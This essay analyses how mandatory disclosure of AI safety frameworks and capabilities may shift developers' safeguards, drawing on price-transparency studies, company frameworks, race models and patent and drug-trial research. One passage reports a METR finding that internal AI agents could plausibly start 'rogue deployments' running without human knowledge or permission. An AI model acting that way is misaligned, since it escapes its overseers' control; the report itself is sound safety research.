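Other conditions of the pay model don't hold for AI developers. In the model, a firm faces many workers, none of whom can change the rules. A developer faces a few governments that can pass a law if it refuses their requests, so refusing is riskier. These governments are more like a union, and pay transparency hardly changed average wages where unions did the bargaining. A wage in the model is also purely a cost to the firm, whereas a safeguard often benefits the developer. Good security protects its most valuable property from theft, and monitoring may catch misuse before it leads to a lawsuit.

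Developers also share the risk of a catastrophe, because one involving a single company's model could hurt people everywhere and bring strict regulation on the whole industry. A company that has already paid for a safeguard may even want the law to require it, since rivals would then bear the same cost. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organization GovAI, that the companies' voluntary frameworks became a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the European Union.

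No study has measured the precedent effect among AI developers. The nearest thing to evidence is Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, about eight weeks after California's law took effect. According to Williams and Freund, the new version specifies the safeguards Anthropic would need at only one level of capability beyond its current models, down from two. Anthropic also deals with its legal obligations in a separate document, as OpenAI does in its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

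In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic says it found fixed lists of future safeguards "overly rigid" and keeps legal duties in separate documents so that the policy can focus on the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most. A developer that feared setting precedents might well make the same choices, but Anthropic does not give that as its reason. The precedent effect in AI is therefore still an analogy, though one with a plausible mechanism.

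### When competitors can read each other's terms

Rival developers read the same documents as governments and customers, but they have no reason to demand anything from the developer. They might copy the safeguards they read about, or relax their own in response. Economists have studied several markets in which competitors suddenly could see each other's terms.

In October 1993 the Danish competition authority decided to publish what builders actually paid for ready-mixed concrete. Suppliers had rigid list prices but gave confidential discounts, often of a quarter or more. The authority hoped builders would shop around if they could see the real prices. It collected invoices from 18 plants in three regions. For each plant it published the list price, the average price and the average of the five lowest prices.

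*Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) found that prices rose by 15 to 20 percent within a year, while general inflation was 1 to 2 percent. The change was sharpest in and around Aarhus, where the plants in the sample had nearly the whole market. Prices there rose by 20 to 25 percent between April and July 1994, just after the authority released its first figures. The prices of the four competing plants varied by up to 30 percent around their average early in the period, but by 2 to 4 percent at the end, by which time the suppliers had abandoned their largest discounts.

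Albaek and colleagues explain this with an old idea in economics, that a supplier who secretly undercuts its rivals wins customers until the rivals notice. After publication, rivals could notice within months and cut their own prices, so suppliers had little to gain from undercutting. They could stop undercutting each other without making an agreement.

Other explanations fit poorly. Construction was recovering, but the industry had ample spare capacity. In 1987 it had produced over 50 percent more concrete than in 1994 while using only about 41 percent of its capacity. The price of cement also fell. The study has a serious gap, because the authority declined to share its earlier prices and no figures were available for other regions. The pay mechanism might also explain part of the rise, since a builder who learned of a neighbor's discount could ask for the same. The Danish data can't separate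 the two explanations. The authority stopped publishing prices in December 1996.

Chile offers a better test because its government introduced disclosure in stages. From March 2012, petrol stations around Santiago had to post their prices on a public website and update them within 15 minutes of any change. The rest of the country followed by July. Luco (2019), in *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?*, used the staggered timing to study six cities and found that stations' margins rose by 9 percent on average.

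Both stations and drivers could use the website, and some drivers used it much more than others. Luco measured this with location data from a smartphone app for finding petrol prices. Margins rose least, and in places fell, where drivers searched most, because expensive stations there lost business. Where few drivers searched, the website mainly helped stations monitor each other's prices.

Luco also reviews research from other countries. On Italian motorways, signs showing the prices at nearby stations cut margins by 20 percent on average. In Perth, Australia, stations had to report the next day's prices to the authorities, and they took twelve years to learn how to coordinate as a cartel using the system. An AI disclosure law that has been in force for less than a year may not have had its full effect yet.

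### What happens to pay when employers see the going rate

Cullen, Li and Perez-Truglia (2022), in *What's My Employee Worth?*, studied a tool from the largest American payroll company that shows employers the median salary for a job title. They compared 586 firms that gained access with 1,419 similar firms that did not. For jobs that firms looked up, the average gap between new employees' salaries and the median fell from 19.8 percent to 14.9 percent with the tool, as salaries moved toward the median from both above and below. Salaries did not change this way in jobs the same firms did not look up.

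Overall average pay did not measurably change, but it rose by 5 to 7 percent in low-skill jobs, probably because higher pay helped firms keep their staff, although the evidence on retention is weaker. Only employers could see the figures, so workers using the tool to bargain cannot explain these results. In Cullen and colleagues' model, some firms bid too little because they underestimate what others are offering. If every firm can see market pay, competition increases and average pay rises.

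Executive pay also converged after disclosure. In 1934, new federal rules made listed American companies disclose what they paid their top officers, and politicians hoped that public anger would force pay down. In *Does Disclosure affect CEO Pay Setting?*, Mas (2016) could measure the effect because the Federal Trade Commission had collected pay records for 1928 to 1932, before pay was public. Mas followed more than 350 firms into the years after disclosure.

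The average pay of chief executives did not fall relative to the incomes of other high earners, and may have risen. Executives with low pay for their firm's size and industry gained, while most of those with high pay kept it. Only about the top 2 percent lost heavily, and pay at the very top fell by about 80 percent. The Great Depression and new tax rates make it hard to be sure that disclosure caused these changes. But Mas found no similar narrowing in the earnings of hourly workers across factories, which is evidence against a general change in the labor market as the cause.

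### Why terms draw together, and who gains

Making safeguards visible can make them more similar across developers. A developer that was unsure what was standard learns it and moves toward it. One with stronger safeguards than its rivals learns that it could do less, and one with weaker safeguards may be challenged by someone who can point to what the others do.

The dominant effect seems to depend on who can act on the information. Suppliers of concrete reacted faster than builders, so the discounts disappeared. Drivers who searched for cheap petrol held margins down. Underpaid executives could point to their peers' pay, and outsiders put little pressure on ordinary pay packages. Public anger affected only the most extreme salaries.

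A developer pays for a safeguard while other people get much of the benefit, as with a seller's discount on concrete. If only developers read each other's frameworks carefully, the concrete case suggests that they will drop the most generous safeguards first. If customers or officials compare frameworks and avoid or investigate the developer with the weakest safeguards, those safeguards should improve. The salary study suggests a third outcome, in which developers with strong safeguards and those with weak ones both move toward the middle, and the average stays about the same.

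None of these markets involved safety. A price is also a single number, while safeguards come in many kinds, and an outsider may struggle to tell whether one company's monitoring is better than another's. This should make convergence slower and less complete than it was in the concrete market. Developers may also find it easier to match each other's documents than to provide the same level of protection.

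### How frameworks tie safeguards to what rivals do

The three best-known frameworks all make a company's safeguards depend partly on its competitors. Under a provision added in April 2025, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for a kind of risk if a rival develops or releases a model with dangerous capabilities of that kind and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards at "a level more protective than the other AI developer".

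Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause soon after OpenAI published it. A passage on ordinary decisions about releasing a model drew less attention. Under it, OpenAI's internal safety group considers how much risk other companies' models already pose, including "any public evidence of the safeguards applied for those models". A rival's transparency report is such evidence, so disclosure laws can influence OpenAI's decisions even if it never uses the clause on lowering requirements. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so the wording may change.

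Google DeepMind once warned in its *Frontier Safety Framework* that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. It removed that warning in September 2025 but kept a statement that some safeguards work for society only if all relevant organizations provide similar protection.

The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still allows the company to take rivals into account. The company reasons that if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". It can also judge its own security adequate if it is at least as strong as that of similar models. OpenAI has to announce that it is lowering its standards and keep them above a careless rival's, but this passage in Google DeepMind's framework contains neither condition.

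Anthropic has changed its position the most. Williams and Freund trace the history. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 it broadened the exception to cover any developer that was passing, or about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. But as late as May 2025, Anthropic still promised to restrict deployment and pause training if it could not put the required safeguards in place.

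The 2026 rewrite reversed the starting point. Anthropic previously began from a high level of safeguards and could come down if rivals fell short. It now begins from a lower level and promises to go higher in certain circumstances:

- If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
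- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will "meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors", and delay if necessary.
- If one competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay anything.

"Highly capable" models are those that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields where rapid progress might threaten international security. Only the third promise applies to other models.

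### Race to the top or permission to match the weakest

Anthropic has long argued that publishing a strong policy starts a "race to the top", in which companies have a reason to improve their safeguards when competitors do. Anthropic (2026) said this part of its plan had worked when it announced the rewrite of its policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks, and some companies installed classifiers against biological weapons that resembled Anthropic's.

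There is good evidence that safety frameworks spread among developers. Google DeepMind published its first in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such policies and finds the same components in them, including thresholds at which a dangerous capability requires new safeguards.

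Companies also read each other's policies. A footnote in Google DeepMind's framework links to Anthropic's and OpenAI's, but it also links to British government guidance, so some companies may have been responding more to officials than to rivals. A company can also adopt a framework without adopting any new safeguard. The classifiers are better evidence of a race to the top because they are actual safeguards, though Anthropic's account does not establish that the other companies would otherwise have gone without them.

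The opposing argument is that publication lets every developer justify matching the weakest safeguards. Anthropic made a similar argument in its rewritten policy. It said that if one company paused while others pressed on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. It therefore dropped the implied promise to pause. It also turned some planned safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, including a security standard meant to stop governments from stealing a model.

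Critics objected to version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes it as abandoning many commitments because of competition, including a commitment not to proceed if that would be dangerous. Williams and Freund agree that the collective problem is real, but worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adopting the new risk reports that Anthropic introduced alongside it.

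So far the evidence for downward matching concerns promises about future models. Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguards in February, and in July it still said that the situation it feared, in which one careful developer pauses while others press on, "has not yet arisen". The evidence for upward matching includes at least some safeguards in use. I would not put much weight on this difference, because the companies expect to need more burdensome safeguards for later models, and those will be the real test of their promises.

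Neither side's evidence isolates the effect of disclosure. Most of the convergence happened while publication was voluntary, and Anthropic might have feared careless rivals even more if those rivals had kept their safeguards secret.

A legal duty to publish could lead OpenAI to lower its safeguards or Anthropic to raise its own, because their clauses require proof of different things. OpenAI must confirm that a rival lacks comparable safeguards before it lowers its own. Anthropic's promise to match its rivals takes effect only when it has strong evidence that their safeguards are good. If everything stayed secret, OpenAI would have to keep its higher standard and Anthropic could keep its lower one. Disclosure could release OpenAI from part of its standard if it revealed a careless rival, or oblige Anthropic to raise its standard if it showed that every rival was careful.

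Under these rules, a single careless company is enough to let OpenAI use its exception. It also releases Anthropic from its promise to match its competitors, which applies only if all of them are careful. Much therefore depends on whether governments and customers use the published information to pressure the weakest developer before its rivals use it to justify doing less.

Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which of its scenarios applies. Published safeguards would provide only part of that information. To know whether it has a significant lead, the company also needs to know what its competitors' unreleased models can do.

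## What developers do when they learn each other's capabilities

A developer that learns it is far ahead of its rivals can take more time over safety, while one that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry. Disclosing capabilities could therefore change how carefully companies work, even if it revealed nothing about their safeguards. It could also help rivals directly by showing them what is possible and sometimes which approaches to try.

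### A race that rewards cutting corners

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. They concluded that the race becomes more dangerous as the teams learn more about each other's capabilities, and even about their own.

1. Each of *n* teams has a capability, *x*, which is equally likely to take any value between 0 and µ.
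2. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest score, *x* − *s*, builds its AI first.
4. The winner's AI works with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

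µ determines how much cutting corners helps a team win the race. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to the team's score, which often decides the race if capabilities range from 0 to 1 but seldom does if they range from 0 to 10.

Suppose first that no team knows any capability, including its own. They all choose the same safety level:

*s* = µ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1

A slightly less careful team wins a little more often, but it also risks a disaster in races it would have won anyway. At this level of safety, the gain and the loss are equal.

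If each team knows only its own capability, its choice depends on *x*:

*s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1

Weak teams take the most risk because they will probably lose if they are careful. A strong team will probably win even if it is careful, so cutting corners mostly endangers its own victory.

If every team knows every capability, the leader's safety depends only on its lead over the runner-up, Δ:

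*s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1

The runner-up can overtake a leader with safety *s* by lowering its own safety to just under *s* − Δ. Its payoff is then about *s* − Δ, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it lets the leader win. The leader has to reduce its own safety to Δ/*e*, the level at which overtaking is no longer worthwhile.

### Two teams with and without disclosure

Suppose there are two teams, capabilities run from 0 to 2, and enmity is 1. If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, both choose complete safety. A team that lowered its safety by 0.1 would win about 5 percentage points more often. But it would add a 10 percent risk of disaster to the half of races it would have won anyway, which cancels the gain.

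Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.6 and 1.4. If each team knows only its own capability, they choose safety levels of 0.8 and 0.7. The stronger team wins, with a 20 percent chance of disaster. If both capabilities are public, the stronger team sees that its lead is only 0.2 and lowers its safety to 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent.

Disclosure has the opposite effect if the weaker team's capability is only 0.4. The leader sees that its lead is 1.2 and chooses complete safety, whereas with private information it would still have run a 20 percent risk. But a lead greater than 1 occurs in only a quarter of possible pairings. Averaged over all pairings, the chance of disaster is 33 percent with private information and 42 percent with public information.

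The comparison changes with the assumptions, as these results from the model's formulas for two teams show.

| Enmity | Range of capabilities | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows its own | If both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0 to 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

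In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers knew almost nothing about their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard building AI would be. Today's frontier developers test their models throughout development. A law that makes them publish the results would therefore move them from private toward public information, which in this model can raise or lower the risk.

Public information is safer in the last row because enmity is lower there, meaning the rivals mind losing less. With public information, halving enmity doubles the leader's safety for any given lead, up to the maximum, because the runner-up sooner stops trying to catch up. With private information, halving enmity raises the safety of a team with a given capability by only a third.

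The risk of disaster also depends on the number of teams. If enmity is 0.5 and capabilities run from 0 to 4, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 12 to 27 percent under public information, but lowers it from 4.7 to 4.0 percent under private information. An extra team makes it more likely that somebody is close behind the leader, which is dangerous only if the leader knows. It also makes it less likely that all the teams are weak, which reduces the risk under private information because disasters there come from weak winners.

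### When the stronger team can lose

In Armstrong and colleagues' model the highest score always wins, so even a tiny lead settles the race. Real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, studied two rival states and gave the one with the lower score some chance of winning. The probability that a state wins is

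*P* = 1/(1 + exp(−*m* × *d*))

where *d* is its score minus its rival's and *m* is the **decisiveness** of the race, or how surely the higher score wins. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins 55 percent of the time at *m* = 1, 77 percent at *m* = 6 and 98 percent at *m* = 20.

What rivals do when they learn that they are equally capable depends on decisiveness (*m*). Suppose both start from complete safety, enmity is 1, and one of them lowers its safety by 0.1. At *m* = 2, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 55 percent, which doesn't justify the added risk of disaster. At *m* = 10, it rises to 73 percent. The payoffs imply that equally capable rivals settle on a safety of 1 at *m* = 2, 0.4 at *m* = 5 and 0.2 at *m* = 10. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, they would take no precautions.

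Public information therefore has two opposing effects, since rivals compete less when they discover a wide gap and cut corners when they discover a narrow one. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, where capabilities run from 0 to 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, the second effect is stronger than the first only when *m* is above about 6. Below that, private information is the most dangerous. As luck becomes more important, rivals who know they are evenly matched quickly become more careful, while a weak state that knows only its own capability still takes risks to catch up with a rival it imagines to be strong. Private information is never safer than a situation in which no state knows any capabilities, including its own.

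The crossover at 6 depends on the other numbers in the example, so it can't be applied directly to the AI industry. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development and high when each new version improves on an existing one. In 2023 they warned against hype about language models, citing experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. Progress since then has been much faster than those experts expected, and developers now often build new models by improving known methods. Both facts suggest the race has become more decisive, but nobody has measured by how much.

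How much risk competitors will accept also depends on how much the winner gains. States competing to build a slightly better fighter jet have little reason to risk a disaster, even if they are bitter rivals. By the same reasoning, AI developers might stay careful when competing over next month's product release, but not when racing to automate AI research if they think the winner will gain a permanent lead.

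### Disasters caused by the loser

Armstrong and colleagues also assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this by making overall safety a weighted average:

γ × the winner's safety + (1 − γ) × the loser's safety

If γ is 1, only the winner matters, and if it is 0.5, both matter equally. Risk rises as γ falls, whatever the states know about each other. Each state bears the full competitive disadvantage of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit, as with reducing pollution. With enmity of 0.9 and no information about capabilities, moving from γ = 1 to γ = 0.5 cuts the safety each state chooses by 45%, unless that safety was already at the maximum.

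AI developers probably resemble the shared case, because a company can cause harm without being in the lead. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that these agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made those deployments hard to shut down.

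In the model, a state that is less concerned about a disaster than its rival takes fewer precautions, and the more cautious state responds by taking fewer as well. A laggard known to be reckless could therefore make a race more dangerous even if it is unlikely to win.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager observe in their plain-language summary on the Effective Altruism Forum that leading AI companies regularly published capability results and still invested heavily in safety research, contrary to what Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts. This is weak evidence for their own model, since the companies might have invested even more if they had kept their results secret. The researchers also caution against relying too much on any single model, including theirs.

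### Wide and narrow gaps in earlier races

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with Cold War examples. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build its own intercontinental missiles. In 1961 it discovered that the Soviet Union had 4, compared with its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that honest disclosure might have prevented this race. But the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so most of the build-up came after it learned it was ahead.

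The launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957 fits the model better. It showed Americans that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in a field where President Eisenhower had put little emphasis on speed. The United States reorganized its delayed program and launched a satellite in January 1958. By contrast, South Africa assembled its first nuclear weapon in secret in 1979, and no rival raced to match it.

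Emery-Xu and colleagues also point to countries that stayed out of the nuclear race knowing they were far behind. But those countries had other reasons to stay out, such as the threat of retaliation and the technical help they received under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The cases make both effects plausible but can't show which is more common.

### People in a simulated AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online, paired them and asked each to play a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which advanced their company by 1 step, or Unsafe, which advanced it by 1.5 steps.

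Choosing Unsafe also earned a player more immediately. If one player chose Unsafe and the other chose Safe, the first earned 2.4 units and the second earned 0.6. They earned 2 each if both chose Unsafe and 1 each if both chose Safe. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player with more steps at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split it.

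However, a winner could suffer a setback and lose all earnings from the race. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. For a winner who had always chosen Unsafe, the risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

The main analysis covered 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. Participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and about 56 percent of the time in both the 60 and 90 percent groups. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted a difference between the latter two groups and found none. They had also predicted, incorrectly, that people's choices among gambles would be related to their choices in the race.

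The researchers devised their analyses of competition after seeing these results. Participants tended to copy their opponents. Their odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people less safe, is weaker. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step of lead reduced a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely significant, and it lost significance when the analysis left out first-round choices. In a simpler analysis that didn't separate cases by the players' previous choices, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, possibly because people who prefer Unsafe tend to get ahead by choosing it.

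The evidence that players copied their opponents is weaker in the preregistered analysis, which allowed for lasting differences between pairs. For players who had just chosen Safe, an opponent's Unsafe choice raised the odds of switching to Unsafe by about a third, compared with about 90 percent in the corresponding version of the main analysis. The smaller estimate narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

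The experiment cannot show whether disclosure makes a race safer, because every participant could always see the opponent's progress and choices. Hiding this information from half the pairs would be a much better test. The setback also hurt only the winner, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone. Companies also have far more at stake than participants competing for £2.

Anthropic was also reacting to its competitors when it dropped its pledge to pause, but it could see much of what they were doing from their public products, without any disclosure law.

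### What rivals learn from a published result

In the race models, a team can learn how capable its rival is but can't become more capable as a result. In reality, a disclosure that reveals a wide gap between teams may also help the follower close it. Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.6 and 0.9, with enmity of 1 and public information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader's safety is 0.7. If the follower learns enough from the leader's published results to reach 1.3, the leader's safety drops to 0.3.

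Patents provide good evidence that publication spreads technical knowledge. An American law of 1999 required the patent office to publish most applications 18 months after filing, rather than waiting until it granted the patent. This brought publication forward by about a year and a half. *Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2023) compared American patents with patents on the same inventions in Europe, where patent offices had long published applications after 18 months. An earlier version of the study covered 316,563 such pairs.

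After the law took effect, later inventors cited the American patents 14.7 percent more often over ten years, and the patents gathered their first few citations 25 to 29 percent sooner. Near-identical patents became less alike, and applicants abandoned fewer applications, which suggests that inventors wasted less effort duplicating each other's work. Research spending rose by 4 percent at listed companies where the law sped up publication by about 16 months more than at otherwise similar firms.

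Twenty-six Nobel laureates opposed early publication of patent applications because they feared it would harm inventors and reduce innovation. Overall, it seems to have done the reverse. That is good for patents, but faster imitation is less clearly good if the technology is dangerous and safety research has to keep up.

Patents differ from AI transparency reports in two major ways. A patent must explain how to make the invention, while a transparency report has to summarize risks and can leave out trade secrets. A patent also gives its owner legal protection against copying, so inventors can publish and still earn a return. An AI developer has no such protection for the fact that its model can do something.

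### Learning from failures, and waiting for them

Drug trials are closer to capability evaluations, because they reveal whether a drug worked without necessarily revealing how to make it. *Trials and Terminations* (Krieger, 2021) followed drug projects from 1997 to 2014 that had reached phase II, usually the first major test of whether a drug works. When a competitor abandons a project, the remaining companies face less competition, but they may also learn that the idea behind it is flawed.

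Krieger found that companies responded more to the bad news about the technology. They became 23 percent more likely to end a project after a competitor using the same technology failed. If the competitor was also working on the same disease, the rate more than doubled. Failures in the same market that involved a different technology had no average effect. Krieger estimates that without this learning, companies would have run 3.7 percent more project-quarters of phase II trials, and that the learning moved more than $2 billion of research spending elsewhere.

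An AI developer could likewise save money and time by learning that a rival's training method had failed. But the disclosure laws don't require developers to publish failed research, and companies have an obvious reason not to volunteer it, so published successes are more likely to guide rivals. In *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment*, Frankel, Krieger and colleagues (2025) found that novel drug candidates were more likely than incremental ones to inspire successful later drugs. Similarly, the first report of a new AI capability may teach rivals more than a report that an existing one has improved.

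A duty to disclose results can also slow companies down. In *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*, Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues found that after American regulators tightened the rules on reporting clinical trials in 2017, companies reported 78 percent of completed phase II trials within two years, up from 68 percent. Reporting of unsuccessful trials rose most, from 60 to 75 percent.

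The same companies became slower after the change. The median length of a phase II trial rose from about 700 days to 900. Nearly 70 percent of phase I trials had led to another trial within a year before the change, but fewer than half did afterwards. In cancer trials that had been running for two years, the average number of active sites fell from about eight to fewer than four.

Cunningham and colleagues explain this with a model in which two companies can each test a drug now or later. If their chances of success are closely related, each would like the other to pay for the first test. A more reliable promise of disclosure makes waiting more attractive. Waiting is also attractive if the market has room for only one successful drug, because a company that waits can avoid an expensive trial if its rival succeeds.

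Comparing trials before and after 2017 can't rule out other causes, such as rising costs. But Cunningham and colleagues also found that, only after the rules changed, companies were less likely to start a phase II trial when many related trials had finished but not yet reported. This pattern is hard to explain unless some companies were deliberately waiting.

Patent publication seems to have encouraged research, while trial disclosure seems to have delayed it. Disclosure could have both effects among AI developers. A company that has fallen behind may prefer to wait and make a cheap copy of whatever works, especially if an expensive training run could fail. A leader has nobody to copy and may lose customers and its lead if it waits. Imitation could therefore narrow the gap even if some followers invest less, although no study has tested this in AI.

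### What an evaluation adds to a public release

Once a company releases a model, rivals can test it themselves, so they don't need a transparency report to find out how well it writes software or solves mathematics problems. If a law requires a report only at release, rivals therefore learn less from it about ordinary capabilities than the race models suggest, because in those models information goes straight from private to public.

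Rivals can learn more from a report on a model's dangerous capabilities than from using the model. If a model refuses to help with biological weapons, an outside user may not be able to tell how much help it could give. The developer can test a version without the refusals and publish the result. That result helps officials judge how much the model's safety depends on its safeguards, but it also shows other companies what the underlying model can do.

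Information about unreleased models reveals the most to competitors. California's law requires developers to send summaries of risks from internal use to a state office, not to rivals. Some voluntary disclosures make information about these models public. Anthropic, for example, promises a public risk report every three to six months. The report must cover certain internal models, including any used for large-scale, fully autonomous research, if they pose significantly greater risks than earlier models. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses such risks.

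Competitors could learn from such a report that Anthropic had automated part of its research, before they saw any product that depended on it. Anthropic may redact trade secrets and details of its training methods, but it must disclose that it has made redactions. Competitors might still infer a lot from the report's existence, since Anthropic publishes an extra analysis only when a model has crossed a particular threshold.

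Published scores can also misrepresent how close developers are to each other. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared models that anyone can download with those that companies keep under their own control. It found that the gap between them was almost twice as large on private tests as on public benchmarks. Underestimating the gap is dangerous in a highly decisive race, because a leader that wrongly believes a rival is close has a reason to cut corners.

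More disclosure might correct such mistakes and make a lead visible enough for developers to slow down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model, by Fudenberg and Koh, in which hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain.

METR's study of internal agents shows that evaluators can publish findings about risk without ranking companies. Four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and confidential information about their pace of progress. Each company could redact or anonymize information about itself, and could have left the study without anyone outside knowing. METR reported its conclusions about the group and tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety, so competitors who read the report learned something about the risks they shared but little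 about who was ahead.

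## Whether developers slow down when they can watch each other

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause in AI development if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but warned that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. The economists Fudenberg and Koh start from this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and ask when companies that would all prefer to stop can do so, a problem they return to in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026). In both papers, companies generally find restraint easier when they can see each other's progress, except when rivals distrust each other.

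Fudenberg and Koh's model supports a more favorable view of transparency than the race models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu. In those race models, each team chooses its level of safety once, so it can't respond to its rival's choice. Fudenberg and Koh let firms keep choosing during the race, so a firm can slow down on the condition that its rival does the same.

### A race against a moving safety threshold

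*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* models two firms that each choose a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed) and can change it at any time. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. The safety threshold, which is the highest capability the world can handle safely, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1.

There is no danger while the most capable model is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits can strike at any moment, at a rate λ called the hazard. Until then each firm earns

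profit = exp(α × its own capability − β × its rival's capability)

α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress, and β how much it loses from its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. They discount future profits at a rate *r*.

Racing means developing at speed 1, and pacing means developing at speed *g*, which keeps the best model exactly at the threshold. Suppose *g* is 0.5, α is 0.4, β is 0.2, *r* is 0.3, and the hazard is 0.15 anywhere above the threshold. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has estimated them for the AI industry. If the firms all start at the threshold, their payoffs are as follows, in multiples of a firm's initial profit per unit of time.

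| | Rival always paces | Rival always races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm always paces** | 5.00 | 2.22 |
| **Firm always races** | 6.67 | 4.00 |

When both firms pace, profits grow at 0.1 and the firms discount them at 0.3, so their discounted total is 1/(0.3 − 0.1) = 5. When both race, profits grow at 0.2, but the hazard acts like an extra 0.15 of discounting, so the total is 1/(0.3 + 0.15 − 0.2) = 4.

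If each firm had to choose once and for all, both would race, because racing gives a higher payoff whatever the rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, since each firm would get 4 when both could have had 5 by pacing. But a firm that can watch its rival can instead pace for as long as the rival paces and race forever once it stops. If the rival follows this strategy and reacts at once, a firm that starts racing gets 4 rather than the 6.67 it would get if the rival kept pacing, so it does better to keep pacing and get 5.

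This threat works only for some levels of danger. Fudenberg and Koh find three regions:

- If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), which is 0.10 in the example, the firms race. Both earn more from racing together than from pacing together, so neither fears the other's reaction.
- If it is between 0.10 and (1 − *g*)α, which is 0.20, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Each firm does what it expects the other to do.
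- If it is above 0.20, pacing is an equilibrium and always racing is not. Racing would be a mistake even against a rival that never reacted.

When the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold as profitable as it is under the rising hazard.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because a firm gives up less speed by pacing. If *g* were 0.8 in the example, the cutoffs would fall to 0.04 and 0.08, and the hazard of 0.15 would put the firms in the pacing region. If *g* were 0.2, the cutoffs would rise to 0.16 and 0.32, and the firms would race. Pacing is also generally easier to sustain when firms are more patient, because the worst dangers of a race come later.

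### How long a firm can race unseen

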